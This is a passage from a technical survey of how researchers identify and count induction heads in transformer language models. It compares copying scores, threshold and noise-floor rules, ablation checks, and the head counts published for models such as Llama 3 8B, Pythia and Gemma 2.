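The heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* calls induction heads don't simply copy in ordinary text either. In the sentences about names, later heads use the output of 5.5 and 6.9 to find where the repeated name first appeared. To test this, the study replaced the outputs of the induction heads and of some heads that detect repeated tokens with outputs from other sentences. Wrong position information reduced the model's preference for the correct name by at least 88% as much as altering the later heads directly, while a different name with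 the right position reduced it by less than 8% as much. So in this task, these heads pass on a position, not a token. The copying score can't detect this because it counts only direct contributions to the logits.

Showing that a head has the two-head mechanism takes more work. *Interpretability in the Wild* looked for earlier heads whose output affects the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9, and found 4.11 and 2.2. These two also attend to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model when the input is random. The study looked for the alternative, query-based mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2, and found no significant effect. It did not analyse the weights of 5.5 and 6.9 as Elhage and colleagues had done for their two-layer model.

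Surveys of thousands of heads rarely include this step. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge in a footnote that they mean "behavioural induction heads", and that confirming a true induction head would require studying its mechanism. Like most surveys, theirs therefore counts heads that behave in a certain way on an artificial input.

The behavioural definition may also miss heads. In a reply to a comment, the post's author describes a test on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant text but had low induction scores. The author didn't know whether these heads performed some form of induction on natural text.

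### Copying tokens and copying words

A copying score can avoid some of these problems by measuring a head's effect on the model's final prediction. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* for every head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They also separated heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name.

Feucht and colleagues test token copying with two prompts. In the "clean" prompt, a string of random tokens appears twice, so the model can copy the next token from the first half. In the "corrupted" prompt, other random tokens replace the first half, which leaves nothing to copy. They take one head's output from the clean run, at the position where the model predicts the next token, and insert it at the same position in the corrupted run. The head's token-copying score is the average increase in the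 probability of the correct token.

The concept-copying score is used to find heads that copy whole words. The first half of the prompt ends with a name or phrase of several tokens, drawn from a set of 1,024. The second half stops after the first token of that name, and the model has to predict the second. The head's output is then inserted one position earlier, before the name begins, and the score is the resulting increase in the probability of the name's second token. A head that raises this probability there is probably carrying the whole name. In every model, the largest effect was at least three times smaller with random tokens, used as a control, than with names.

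Both scores include a head's effects through later layers and keep their sign and size. To score well, a head must read from the right place and write the right thing, so each score covers both halves of the definition. However, because the test inserts one head's output at a time, a head that contributes only in combination with others may score low.

Feucht and colleagues also measured attention, weighting it by the length of the value vector at each position, which reduces the influence of attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, token-copying scores had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token on random text, the usual prefix-matching measure. Attention therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in copying between heads in that model. The correlation was significant in all four models, so prefix matching is a useful but incomplete guide to which heads copy.

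The heads with the highest concept-copying scores were mostly different from those with the highest token-copying scores, and the two scores were uncorrelated. Concept copiers were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token copiers were more scattered and more common in late layers. When the model was about to copy "windowpane", which Llama 2 splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token copiers attended to "window" and concept copiers to "ane". Concept-copying scores had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token of a name.

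The division isn't absolute, since head 11.2 in Llama 2 7B had the third-highest token-copying score but also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a word.

To test whether token copiers and concept copiers do different work, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform, with 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama 2 7B, removing the top token copiers ruined the copying of random tokens but left translation intact. Removing the top concept copiers reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on literal copying. The model could still copy English words after either change, presumably by using the remaining group. With 32 token copiers removed, Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension instead of copying it exactly.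 Removing token copiers had less clear results in Pythia 6.9B.

A survey that uses repeated random tokens is likely to miss most concept copiers, because its input contains no words for them to copy. In Llama 2 7B, some concept copiers, such as head 13.23, did attend to the next random token, but none scored above 0.20 for doing so.

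## How the cut-off decides the count

Pythia 1B has 3, 6, 11 or 33 induction heads, depending on the minimum score Xu requires. Scores have no natural boundary between induction heads and the rest, so researchers have to choose a rule for counting them. They use a fixed threshold, a set share of the heads, a multiple of uniform attention, or a noise floor based on random target positions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* applies several of these rules to the same models, which makes the rules' effects easy to compare.

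### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold counts every head that reaches a set score. In Crosbie and Shutova's survey of Llama 3 8B, for example, about 3% of heads reach 0.3. Any number of heads can pass, including none, so the count can show whether induction heads are common or rare. The threshold is also easy to interpret, since a head at 0.3 puts an average of 30% of its attention on the target.

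That interpretation doesn't apply to TransformerLens' default scale, where 0.3 corresponds to about twice as much attention. Choosing 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.4 is also a matter of judgement, because heads just below the cut-off behave almost like heads just above it.

A few unusual inputs can push a head's average score over the threshold. To guard against this, *The heads hypothesis* (2021), a study of the language model BERT, assigns a role to a head only if the head's mean score across inputs exceeds the threshold with a p-value below 0.05. This makes the count less sensitive to the choice of inputs, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold.

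### A set share of the heads

Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% of heads in each model as induction heads, to separate meaningful ones from what they call the "long tail" of other heads. The rule works on either scale. It also suits their main experiment, which compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task shown in a prompt's examples. Taking the top 2% for each kind gives two groups of equal size.

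A top-2% rule selects 2% of heads in every model, so it can't measure how common induction heads are. It selects about 1 head in Pythia 70M and 24 in GPT-2 XL, regardless of their scores. It would also select 2% of the heads in an untrained model with no induction heads. Nor does the rule show whether the lowest-scoring head it selects does any induction, or whether the next head down does just as much.

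Other studies choose in advance how many heads to take, so their numbers should not be read as counts of the induction heads in a model. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* uses the 50 heads with the highest scores, and *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) identifies the k highest-scoring heads as the model's induction heads. Setting the number is reasonable when the aim is to choose heads for an experiment, and researchers can vary it to see whether it matters. Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% of heads and then the top 3%. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* needed no cut-off because it removed heads progressively, starting with those that had high scores.

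Selecting a fixed share of heads can also influence a result less visibly. Xu reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in three models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Xu ranked heads by how varied their outputs became over training, then counted how many of the top-ranked heads fitted a known attention pattern. Xu selected the top 30 heads from each of the two models with 144 heads, and the top 80 from the model with 384. Each selection is 20.8% of the model's heads, so no result could have been higher than that. The curve of ranked values bends somewhere between 16% and 21% of heads in each model, which is a reason to stop there, but much of the apparent constancy comes from selecting the same share each time.

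### Multiples of uniform attention

Xu's main rule requires an induction head to have a selectivity of at least 50 (written 50×), or 50 times an even share of attention. With one target in a 256-token sequence, selectivity s converts to raw attention as follows:

- attention = s / 255, under the published formula
- attention = s / (255 + s), if the baseline is the head's own average attention to the other positions

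Besides the extreme values for previous-token heads, two results suggest that the code uses the second version. An induction head in a 124-million-parameter model scores 681×, well above the published formula's limit. Under the second version, this score means the head puts about 0.73 of its attention on the target. The other result is that Xu lists a separate baseline for each head in a smaller model. The baseline is 0.004 for most heads in the first layer but 0.003 for the four that attend most to the target, whereas a uniform baseline would be the same for every head.

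The table expresses each cut-off as an amount of attention and gives the number of heads that pass it. OLMo 1B and OLMoE are open models, and OLMoE uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The noise-floor counts are calculated from percentages in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. A dash means Xu gives no count.

| Cut-off | Attention (published formula) | Attention (probable formula) | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
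|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 0.39 | 0.28 | 8 | – | 2 | 3 |
| 50× | 0.20 | 0.16 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 30× | 0.12 | 0.11 | – | 6 | – | 4 |
| 10× | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | 11 | – | – |
| Noise floor (below 2×) | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 71 | 33 | 12 | 70 |
| All heads | | | 384 | 128 | 256 | 256 |

The cut-off affects comparisons between models as well as the counts. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B each have three induction heads at 50×, but Pythia 1B has almost three times as many as OLMo 1B above the noise floor. Pythia 410M has 11 induction heads at 50× and OLMoE has 4, but their counts above the noise floor are almost equal. Those counts make up 27% of all heads in OLMoE and 18.5% in Pythia 410M.

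Expressing a head's score as a multiple of uniform attention can make a weak head look strong. A head at 10× puts only about 4% of its attention on the target. The same multiple is also less strict in a longer context, because selectivity grows with sequence length. Under the published formula, a 50× cut-off requires an attention of 0.39 in a 128-token context but only 0.05 in a 1,024-token context, and no head could reach 50× in a 50-token context.

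On Xu's test, an attention of 0.3 equals 77× under the published formula and 109× under the probable one, so a fixed threshold of 0.3 is stricter than one of 50×. The conversion is approximate for surveys that use repeated blocks, because some heads respond more strongly to long matches than to the single-token matches in Xu's sequences.

### The noise floor

Xu sets the noise floor at the 99th percentile of the selectivities measured on random targets. In Pythia 1B the floor is 1.98×, which corresponds to less than 1% of a head's attention. Heads above the floor attend to the induction target more than chance would easily explain.

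This rule suits the question of how many heads show any trace of induction. In Pythia 410M, 71 heads do. If 1% of heads with no preference for the target crossed the floor by chance, that would account for about four of them, so most of the 71 probably respond to the repeated token. But a head just above the floor puts very little attention on the target. Some heads may also pass for other reasons. For example, a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token could put a little attention on the token next to it.

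The choice of the 99th percentile matters a great deal. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measured the floor at five points during the training of Pythia 1B.

| Training step | 99th percentile of random draws | Highest random draw | Strongest induction head | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47× | 7× | 125× | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86× | 256× | 178× | 33 |
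| 20,000 | 2.08× | 74× | 192× | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45× | 768× | 152× | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98× | 482× | 182× | 33 |

At the end of training, the highest random draw was well above the strongest induction head, so requiring heads to beat every random draw would leave Pythia 1B with no induction heads. Xu attributes these extreme draws to heads with very narrow attention, whose preferred position is sometimes the random target. The 99th percentile is much steadier, and Xu concludes that researchers can set it once per model. But the highest count (43) coincides with the lowest floor (1.45×), so part of the rise and fall after step 20,000 may come from changes in the floor rather than in the heads.

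The published noise-floor results are also inconsistent. Xu recommends 2× as a first filter because it is above the noise floor of every model tested, and reports that 21–38% of heads pass it. Any head that passes 2× must also be above its model's noise floor, yet only 4.7% of heads in OLMo 1B and about 18% in Pythia 160M and 410M are above that floor. If both sets of figures count heads by induction selectivity, one of them must be wrong.

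*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) measured noise with random weights instead of random targets. It counted a head as encoding a relation between words if the head's weights encoded at least 15% of the relation's word pairs. It then applied the same rule to random matrices with the same mean and spread as the model's weights. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. No random matrices passed in five other models. The paper acknowledges that this test would also have justified a lower threshold, but it used 15% so that each head it counted would encode a substantial part of a relation. Even when a noise floor shows that a threshold is high enough to exclude chance, researchers still have to decide how strong a head should be to count.

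### How attention sinks hide induction heads

Xu first found one induction head in Pythia 410M and later found 11, despite using a higher threshold the second time. For the first count, Xu measured each head's selectivity for six patterns: attention to the induction target, the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token itself, and nearby tokens. Each head was labeled only with the pattern it was most selective for, if that selectivity was at least 30×. For the second count, Xu included every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50×, even if it was more selective for another pattern.

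Attention sinks explain part of the difference. The first token and the induction target are one position each, so their selectivities have the same or nearly the same baseline, and a head gets the induction label only if it puts more attention on the target than on the first token. Head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M is labelled "first token" because its selectivity is 287× for the first token and 124× for the induction target, or about 0.53 and 0.33 of its attention by the probable formula. Yet removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test.

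These averages don't show whether the head splits its attention between the target and the first token in every sequence, or attends to the target in some sequences and the first token in others. Either way, labelling the head by its most common behaviour leaves out its induction.

This problem affects many heads because attention sinks are common. The first-token label applies to 54% of heads in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B. (Xu elsewhere gives a figure of at least 70% for this group of models, which is too high for Pythia 1B.) In Pythia 1B, the three heads between 30× and 50× combine induction with attention to the first token, so this method can easily miss them.

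Xu also labelled only the 80 heads, out of 384, whose outputs varied most. Only 3 of the 11 induction heads ranked in the top 30, and some of the others may not have been labelled. The rise from 1 to 11 therefore reflects both labelling fewer heads and allowing only one label per head, and Xu doesn't separate their effects.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, describes the 50× rule as selecting heads whose strongest pattern is induction, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits* applies the rule to all heads, whatever their strongest pattern. Anyone who repeats the count needs to know which version of the rule was used.

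### Choosing a cut-off by ablation

Xu chose the 50× cut-off by ablation, setting the outputs of heads to zero and counting how often the model's top prediction was still the correct token in the 2,000 test sequences. With all its heads intact, Pythia 410M was correct in 74 sequences (3.7%). Ablating the eight heads at 100× or above reduced this to 2. Ablating all 11 heads at 50× or above reduced it to zero, so Xu chose 50× over 100× because of a difference of two sequences.

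Xu then applied the 50× cut-off to three larger models and checked how much of the full effect it captured in each. The control removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table gives the paper's percentages as correct predictions out of 2,000.

| Model | Correct before | Heads removed (50×) | Correct after | Share of the effect | Correct after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
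| Pythia 1B | 81 | 3 | 5 | 94% | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 3 | 1 | 95% | 44 |
| OLMoE | 96 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 26 |

The check supports 50× as a rough default, but the best cut-off differs by model. In OLMo 1B, the two heads above 100× produce the whole 95%, so the third head adds nothing measurable. In OLMoE, 30× and 50× select the same four heads, so its count is the most secure of the three. In Pythia 1B, removing the six heads at 30× or above left one correct prediction, and reaching zero required removing all 11 heads at 10× or above.

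The 50× cut-off for Pythia 410M came from a criterion of zero correct predictions. Applied to Pythia 1B, that criterion gives 11 heads, the same count as in Pythia 410M. Using the 50× cut-off for both models instead gives 11 heads in Pythia 410M and 3 in Pythia 1B. A survey could therefore report no change between the two models if it keeps the criterion constant, or a steep fall if it keeps the cut-off constant.

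The random controls add further doubt. In OLMoE, removing four random heads eliminated 70 of the 96 correct predictions, so a large loss there isn't specific to induction heads. To test how much such controls vary, Xu repeated the control for the 10× cut-off with eight new random selections. In Pythia 1B, which scored 4.05% intact, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The original random selection had raised accuracy to 36.05%. Xu found no consistent explanation and recommends at least five random selections when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

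Ablation also has limits for counting heads. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so once removing the strongest heads has brought it there, ablation can't detect the contribution of weaker ones. Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B also brought accuracy to zero, so that result doesn't prove that the removed heads are induction heads. Xu found a similar case in OLMoE. Head 15 in layer 3 attends to the earlier copy of the current token, and its induction selectivity never exceeded 1× during training. Removing it still lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Ablation finds the heads that the model needs for the task, and these only partly overlap with the heads that show the induction pattern, which a selectivity cut-off counts.

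A cut-off chosen by ablation is also specific to the task used to choose it. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu removed the heads that pass the 50× rule and tested the same three models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, from 59–90%. Calibrating on this task would have given no reason to choose 50×.

### What a survey should publish

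No single cut-off suits every purpose, so a survey should publish enough data for readers to apply their own. The most useful data are the scores of all heads, including the low ones, because readers could then use any threshold or share, or look for a gap in the scores. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists the ten highest scores for each kind of head in two models, which is enough for a recount only if the new cut-off selects no more than ten heads. Xu has released data and code alongside *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which should make it possible to resolve the inconsistency in the noise-floor results.

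Papers that report scores should also describe the test in full: the sequence length, number of copies, start token, token pool and exact formula. Ideally they would publish the code itself, since Xu's published formula and reported values don't agree. Without these details, a reader can rank the heads but can't tell how much attention a score represents.

Reporting counts at several cut-offs would show readers how much the result depends on that choice. *More Than Memory* (2026) does this in a study of how MLP layers affect the retrieval of information from long texts. It fixed its main cut-off in advance, then repeated the count with a lower and a higher one. On one test of the model Qwen3.5, the number of layers with only a weak effect was 6, 12 or 21 out of 32, depending on the cut-off. A table for induction heads might give the number and share of heads above the noise floor and above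 attention levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

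## How many induction heads published surveys find

Most published counts put induction heads at 1–4% of a model's attention heads. That is three heads in some models with about a billion parameters and about 31 in Llama 3 8B. Few of these counts come from studies that mainly aimed to count them. Researchers usually score every head so that they can remove the strongest induction heads, or check that a newly discovered kind of head isn't an induction head.

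### Heatmaps of about 40 models

*Induction Mosaic* covers the widest range of models. It shows a heatmap of prefix-matching scores for each model, with a column for each layer and a cell for each head. Some are small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research, including some with attention heads but no MLPs.

The heatmaps show whether a model has strong induction heads and roughly where they are. They are less useful for counting, because the reader has to judge by eye how bright a cell must be to count, and a model the size of GPT-2 XL has 1,200 cells. They also don't show whether a head copies the token it attends to. Nanda labels each model with the name used to load it in his software library, so anyone can recompute the scores and apply a cut-off.

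*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) includes heatmaps for three Pythia models and three models from Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5 family. High scores are scattered across many heads in the Pythia models but concentrated in a smaller number of dominant heads in the Qwen2.5 models.

### OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues computed prefix-matching and copying scores for every head in OPT-66B, a Meta model with 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 heads. Their prefix-matching test used 100 blocks of 25 to 223 distinct random tokens, with each block shown four times. Their published pseudocode adds up each token's attention to all its earlier targets, so a perfect head scores 1. Crosbie and Shutova say they follow this procedure, which suggests that they also added up the attention to all targets.

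Bansal and colleagues found that "a small subset" of heads had high prefix-matching scores and that more had high copying scores, but they don't give a number for either group. For scale, 1% of the model's heads would be 46 and 3% would be 138.

They don't count the heads that score high on both tests either. They conclude from the two heatmaps that a sparse set of heads can both match prefixes and copy, and call these "plausible induction heads". The high copying scores mostly begin about ten layers later than the high prefix-matching scores, so some heads that match prefixes may copy weakly.

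Copying is also more widespread than prefix matching by another of their measurements. They added up each score over all heads, then recalculated the totals as they removed heads, starting with the least important for 14 language tasks. The copying total fell quickly from the start because even unimportant heads can copy, while the prefix-matching total fell sharply only after they had removed about 40% of the heads.

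### Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B

The clearest count for a widely used model is for Llama 3 8B. Crosbie and Shutova found that 3% of its 1,024 heads, or about 31, score 0.3 or above, and the strongest scores 0.98.

They also scored InternLM2-20B, which has 48 layers of 48 heads, or 2,304 heads in total. They chose this model because it is good at finding a single fact in a long text, which resembles what induction heads do. Their heatmap shows high-scoring heads in various layers.

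In their experiments, Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% and top 3% of heads, which is about 10 and 31 heads in Llama 3 8B, and 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B. The top 3% in Llama 3 8B happens to match the number of heads that score at least 0.3, but in InternLM2-20B that number could be higher or lower than 69.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* finds far fewer induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later version with the same total number of heads. Seven heads exceeded the 95th percentile on both attention and copying. The paper mainly studies ten "opinion heads", which respond when a user suggests an answer, and it scored every head to check that these ten were not induction heads.

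The requirement to copy probably explains most of the difference between 31 and seven. About 51 heads pass on attention alone, more than the number that reach a score of 0.3 in Llama 3 8B, so this attention test was more lenient than Crosbie and Shutova's if the two versions have similar scores.

### Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small

Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers of eight heads, or 208 heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* scored all of them for induction, and head 0 in layer 15 scored highest, at 0.94. The paper also listed the 15 heads whose output on ordinary text differed most from a prediction based on their average behaviour. Four of the 15 are induction heads, with scores of 0.94, 0.37, 0.35 and 0.33. None of the other 11 scores above 0.09.

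Gemma 2 2B therefore has at least four heads with induction scores above 0.3, or 1.9% of the total. The true number may be higher, because the list ranks heads by how unpredictable they are. Across all 208 heads, this measure correlated with the induction score at only 0.45, so a head with a fairly high induction score could easily be missing from the list.

The four heads count equally even though their scores differ widely. One puts nearly all its attention on the target, while the other three each put about a third of theirs there.

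Different papers together name at least five induction heads among the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, though no single survey gives a count. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores. The study of Gemma 2 2B also tested GPT-2 small, comparing each head's output on ordinary and repeated text. The output changed most in heads 5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10, which the study classes as induction heads.

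Xu also found five induction heads in a separately trained 124-million-parameter model with the same layout as GPT-2 small. They are heads 7.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.10, and none of these positions matches any of the five in GPT-2 small.

### The counts side by side

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* labels ten heads in BLOOM-560M and nine in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct as induction heads. In total, it assigns 44 heads in BLOOM-560M and 41 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct to known types. Its score lists include at most ten heads per type, which may have limited the counts.

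The table shows how each study measured and counted induction heads. "50×" is Xu's selectivity cut-off, and a dash means the survey gives a heatmap or a description instead of a number.

| Model | Study | Total heads | Probe | Counting rule | Induction heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Bansal and colleagues | 4,608 | Repeated random tokens for attention, unrepeated ones for copying | None | – | – |
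| InternLM2-20B | Crosbie and Shutova | 2,304 | Repeated random tokens, attention | None | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Crosbie and Shutova | 1,024 | Repeated random tokens, attention | 0.3 or more | about 31 | about 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | 1,024 | Repeated random tokens, attention and copying | Above 95th percentile on both | 7 | 0.7% |
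| Gemma 2 2B | *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* | 208 | Repeated random tokens, attention | 0.3 or more, among 15 listed heads | at least 4 | at least 1.9% |
| OLMoE | Xu | 256 | One repeated pair, attention | 50× | 4 | 1.6% |
| OLMo 1B | Xu | 256 | One repeated pair, attention | 50× | 3 | 1.2% |
| Pythia 1B | Xu | 128 | One repeated pair, attention | 50× | 3 | 2.3% |
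| Pythia 410M | Xu | 384 | One repeated pair, attention | 50× | 11 | 2.9% |
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | Xu | 144 | One repeated pair, attention | 50× | 5 | 3.5% |
| BLOOM-560M | *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* | 384 | Induction score for each head | Labelled by the study | 10 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* | 336 | Induction score for each head | Labelled by the study | 9 | 2.7% |

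Every count based on attention alone finds that between 1.2% and 3.5% of heads are induction heads, in models with 128 to 1,024 heads. This range is narrower than the differences in method would suggest, partly because researchers tend to choose cut-offs that pick out a small, clearly separate group. Still, a fixed threshold could have selected half the heads or none, which didn't happen in these models.

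The induction scores in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* don't fit this pattern. The paper reports an average over all heads of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.54 for Mistral 7B, 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.45 for Gemma 2 9B, and it reports that most heads in a model have similar scores. If these were ordinary prefix-matching scores, most heads in Llama 3.1 8B would pass a threshold of 0.3.

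Crosbie and Shutova's results for Llama 3 8B make such an average almost impossible. If 3% of heads scored 0.98 and the rest scored just under 0.3, the average would be only 0.32. The real average must be far lower, since many heads put most of their attention on the first token. The tests use different versions of Llama and different block lengths, but the longer block should lower the scores. The published averages therefore probably use a different scale from the paper's formula, and they can't be turned into counts.

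### The largest and newest models

Llama 3 70B, which has 5,120 heads, appears to be the largest model in which researchers have identified induction heads. When *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) removed the induction heads it had selected, the model's average accuracy fell from 81% to 1%. Removing random heads lowered it only to 78%. This shows that the model's accuracy depends on the selected heads, but it doesn't measure how common such heads are. OPT-66B is the largest model with a published heatmap of both scores.

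The newest model surveyed seems to be Mistral's Ministral 3 3B. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* scored every head in it, along with those in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using 40 sequences that each showed a 50-token block twice. It selected either the top ten heads or the top 3%, so it doesn't report how many induction heads each model has. Ten heads are about 5% of the heads in Gemma 2 2B but 1.2% of those in Ministral 3 3B.

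There appear to be no published counts for Gemma 3 or Qwen3. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found induction heads in Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model in that family, but they studied what the heads do rather than how many there are. The best counts for recent designs therefore still come from Llama 3 and Gemma 2, both released in 2024.

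### Why a model has several induction heads

GPT-2 small has at least five induction heads and Llama 3 8B has about 31, though one can be enough to continue a repeated pattern. Adam Scherlis reported in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper that two-layer models without MLPs often have just one previous-token head and one induction head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls it a long-standing open question why models have so many "seemingly redundant" induction heads.

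The paper compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's output into many features, each of which responds to a narrow range of inputs. The ten features most strongly tied to head 5.1 responded when at least two consecutive tokens matched earlier text, as in "A B C … A B", where the next token should be C. The top ten for head 5.5 mostly needed only one matching token.

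The researchers confirmed the difference with random tokens. Both heads' induction scores rose as the matching passage got longer, but head 5.1's score jumped once two tokens matched. They also changed passages of ordinary text so that only one token matched instead of several. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored about 0.45. GPT-2 medium showed signs of the same difference.

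A model could benefit from having both heads that match a single token and heads that match a longer sequence. A common word such as "the" has usually appeared many times with different words after it, so matching it alone gives little evidence of what comes next. A longer match gives better evidence, but a model that relied only on long matches would miss many useful repetitions.

A head like 5.1 can therefore score high on repeated blocks but low on Xu's single-token test, so the two tests may count different heads in the same model.

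### Which earlier copy a head attends to

Induction heads also differ in how they respond when a token has occurred several times. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which they found by looking for attention patterns similar to one known induction head's. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and described four of the heads in detail.

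| Head in layer 15 | Where it attends in the repeated phrase | After the third copy is scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the most recent copy | No clear change reported |
| 4 | All copies about equally | Almost ignores the scrambled copy |
| 6 | Mostly the first copy | No clear change reported |
| 7 | All copies, including tokens near the target | Almost ignores the scrambled copy |

The scrambled copy contained the same tokens in a different order, so the token after each one there did not help predict what would come next. Heads 4 and 7 must have used more than the current token to detect this. Over several repetitions, head 7 also learned to attend only to the copies whose order matched the current one.

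This is a short study of one layer in one model, and it chose heads for their similarity to each other. Saanum and colleagues later tested the idea in three sizes of Qwen2.5 and four other models. They first identified induction heads with repeated random tokens. They then built sequences from several fixed orderings of the same tokens, so the right successor depended on which ordering was in use. In every model, some induction heads learned to attend to the right successor, while others kept attending to successors from any ordering.

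The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. One example describes a visitor seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then says that after seeing the Alamo, the visitor remarked on how much they liked "San". Head 19.3 of Qwen2.5 1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2.3 attended about equally to both. The pattern held across 32 prompts, made from 16 sentences with the two options in both orders.

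An induction head's ability to choose the right token depends partly on other heads. When Saanum and colleagues removed head 13.4, which attends to the previous token, induction head 14.3 in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose the right one. They suggest that a chain of such previous-token heads passes information about several preceding tokens forward. Two induction heads with similar weights could therefore behave differently if they receive different information.

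The usual score doesn't distinguish between heads that select the first earlier copy of a token, the latest copy or the copy with the right context. The test shows a block of tokens twice, so each token in the repeat has only one earlier copy, with one successor, and all three kinds of head attend to the same place. The test probably also misses most of the concept copiers that Feucht and colleagues found.

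Some heads with fairly high induction scores may mainly do a different job. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which summarise the task in a prompt. In seven of their 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A survey that lowered its cut-off from the top 2% to the top 10% would therefore count many of them as induction heads.

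### Evidence for redundancy

Specialised heads can still duplicate each other. If two heads can replace each other, removing either should do little damage, while removing both should do much more. Xu found this pattern in a 51-million-parameter model trained on short stories, with an added task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. Four heads attended strongly to the earlier code word.

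| Heads removed | Accuracy on the recall task |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 0.3 | 83.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.7% |
| 0.14 | 77.2% |
| 0.15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |

The four separate losses add up to about 37 percentage points, but removing all four heads together caused a loss of 69. The remaining heads evidently made up for much of the loss when Xu removed only one. However, the four heads are in the first layer, where a head can't use the output of an earlier previous-token head. They retrieve information similarly to induction heads but without the two-head mechanism, so the result is only indirect evidence about induction heads.

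Xu's 124-million-parameter model, which has ordinary induction heads, predicted the correct token in 16.1% of the induction sequences. Removing induction head 8.5, 8.8 or 8.10 alone lowered this by 5 to 10 percentage points. Removing all three, along with three previous-token heads, lowered it by 15 points, to 0.85%. The three separate losses add up to at least as much as the joint loss, whereas backup heads would make the joint loss larger than the sum.

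The correct token often seems to rank first only when several of these heads raise its logit together. Two results make this less certain. Accuracy was already close to zero after the joint removal, so it could hardly have fallen further. Removing six random heads from the same layers also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, about as much as removing the least important of the three induction heads.

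In larger models, induction seems to be spread over more heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* removed heads from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in order of their induction scores and measured the probability of the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. This probability was 0.0042 after removing one head, 0.0014 after ten and 0.0001 after 30. The order of the heads can be informative even if the scores are on an unusual scale, but the gradual decline doesn't show whether the heads do the same thing or contribute in different ways.

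Chen and colleagues found signs that heads can also compensate for each other during training. They compared every head's induction score between versions of a model trained on different data. In Pythia 14M, the scores changed by at most about 0.1 and mostly in the same direction. In Pythia 160M, some heads' scores fell sharply while others' rose. If one head can take over from another, two models could copy equally well with different numbers of strong induction heads.

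## Which layers hold induction heads

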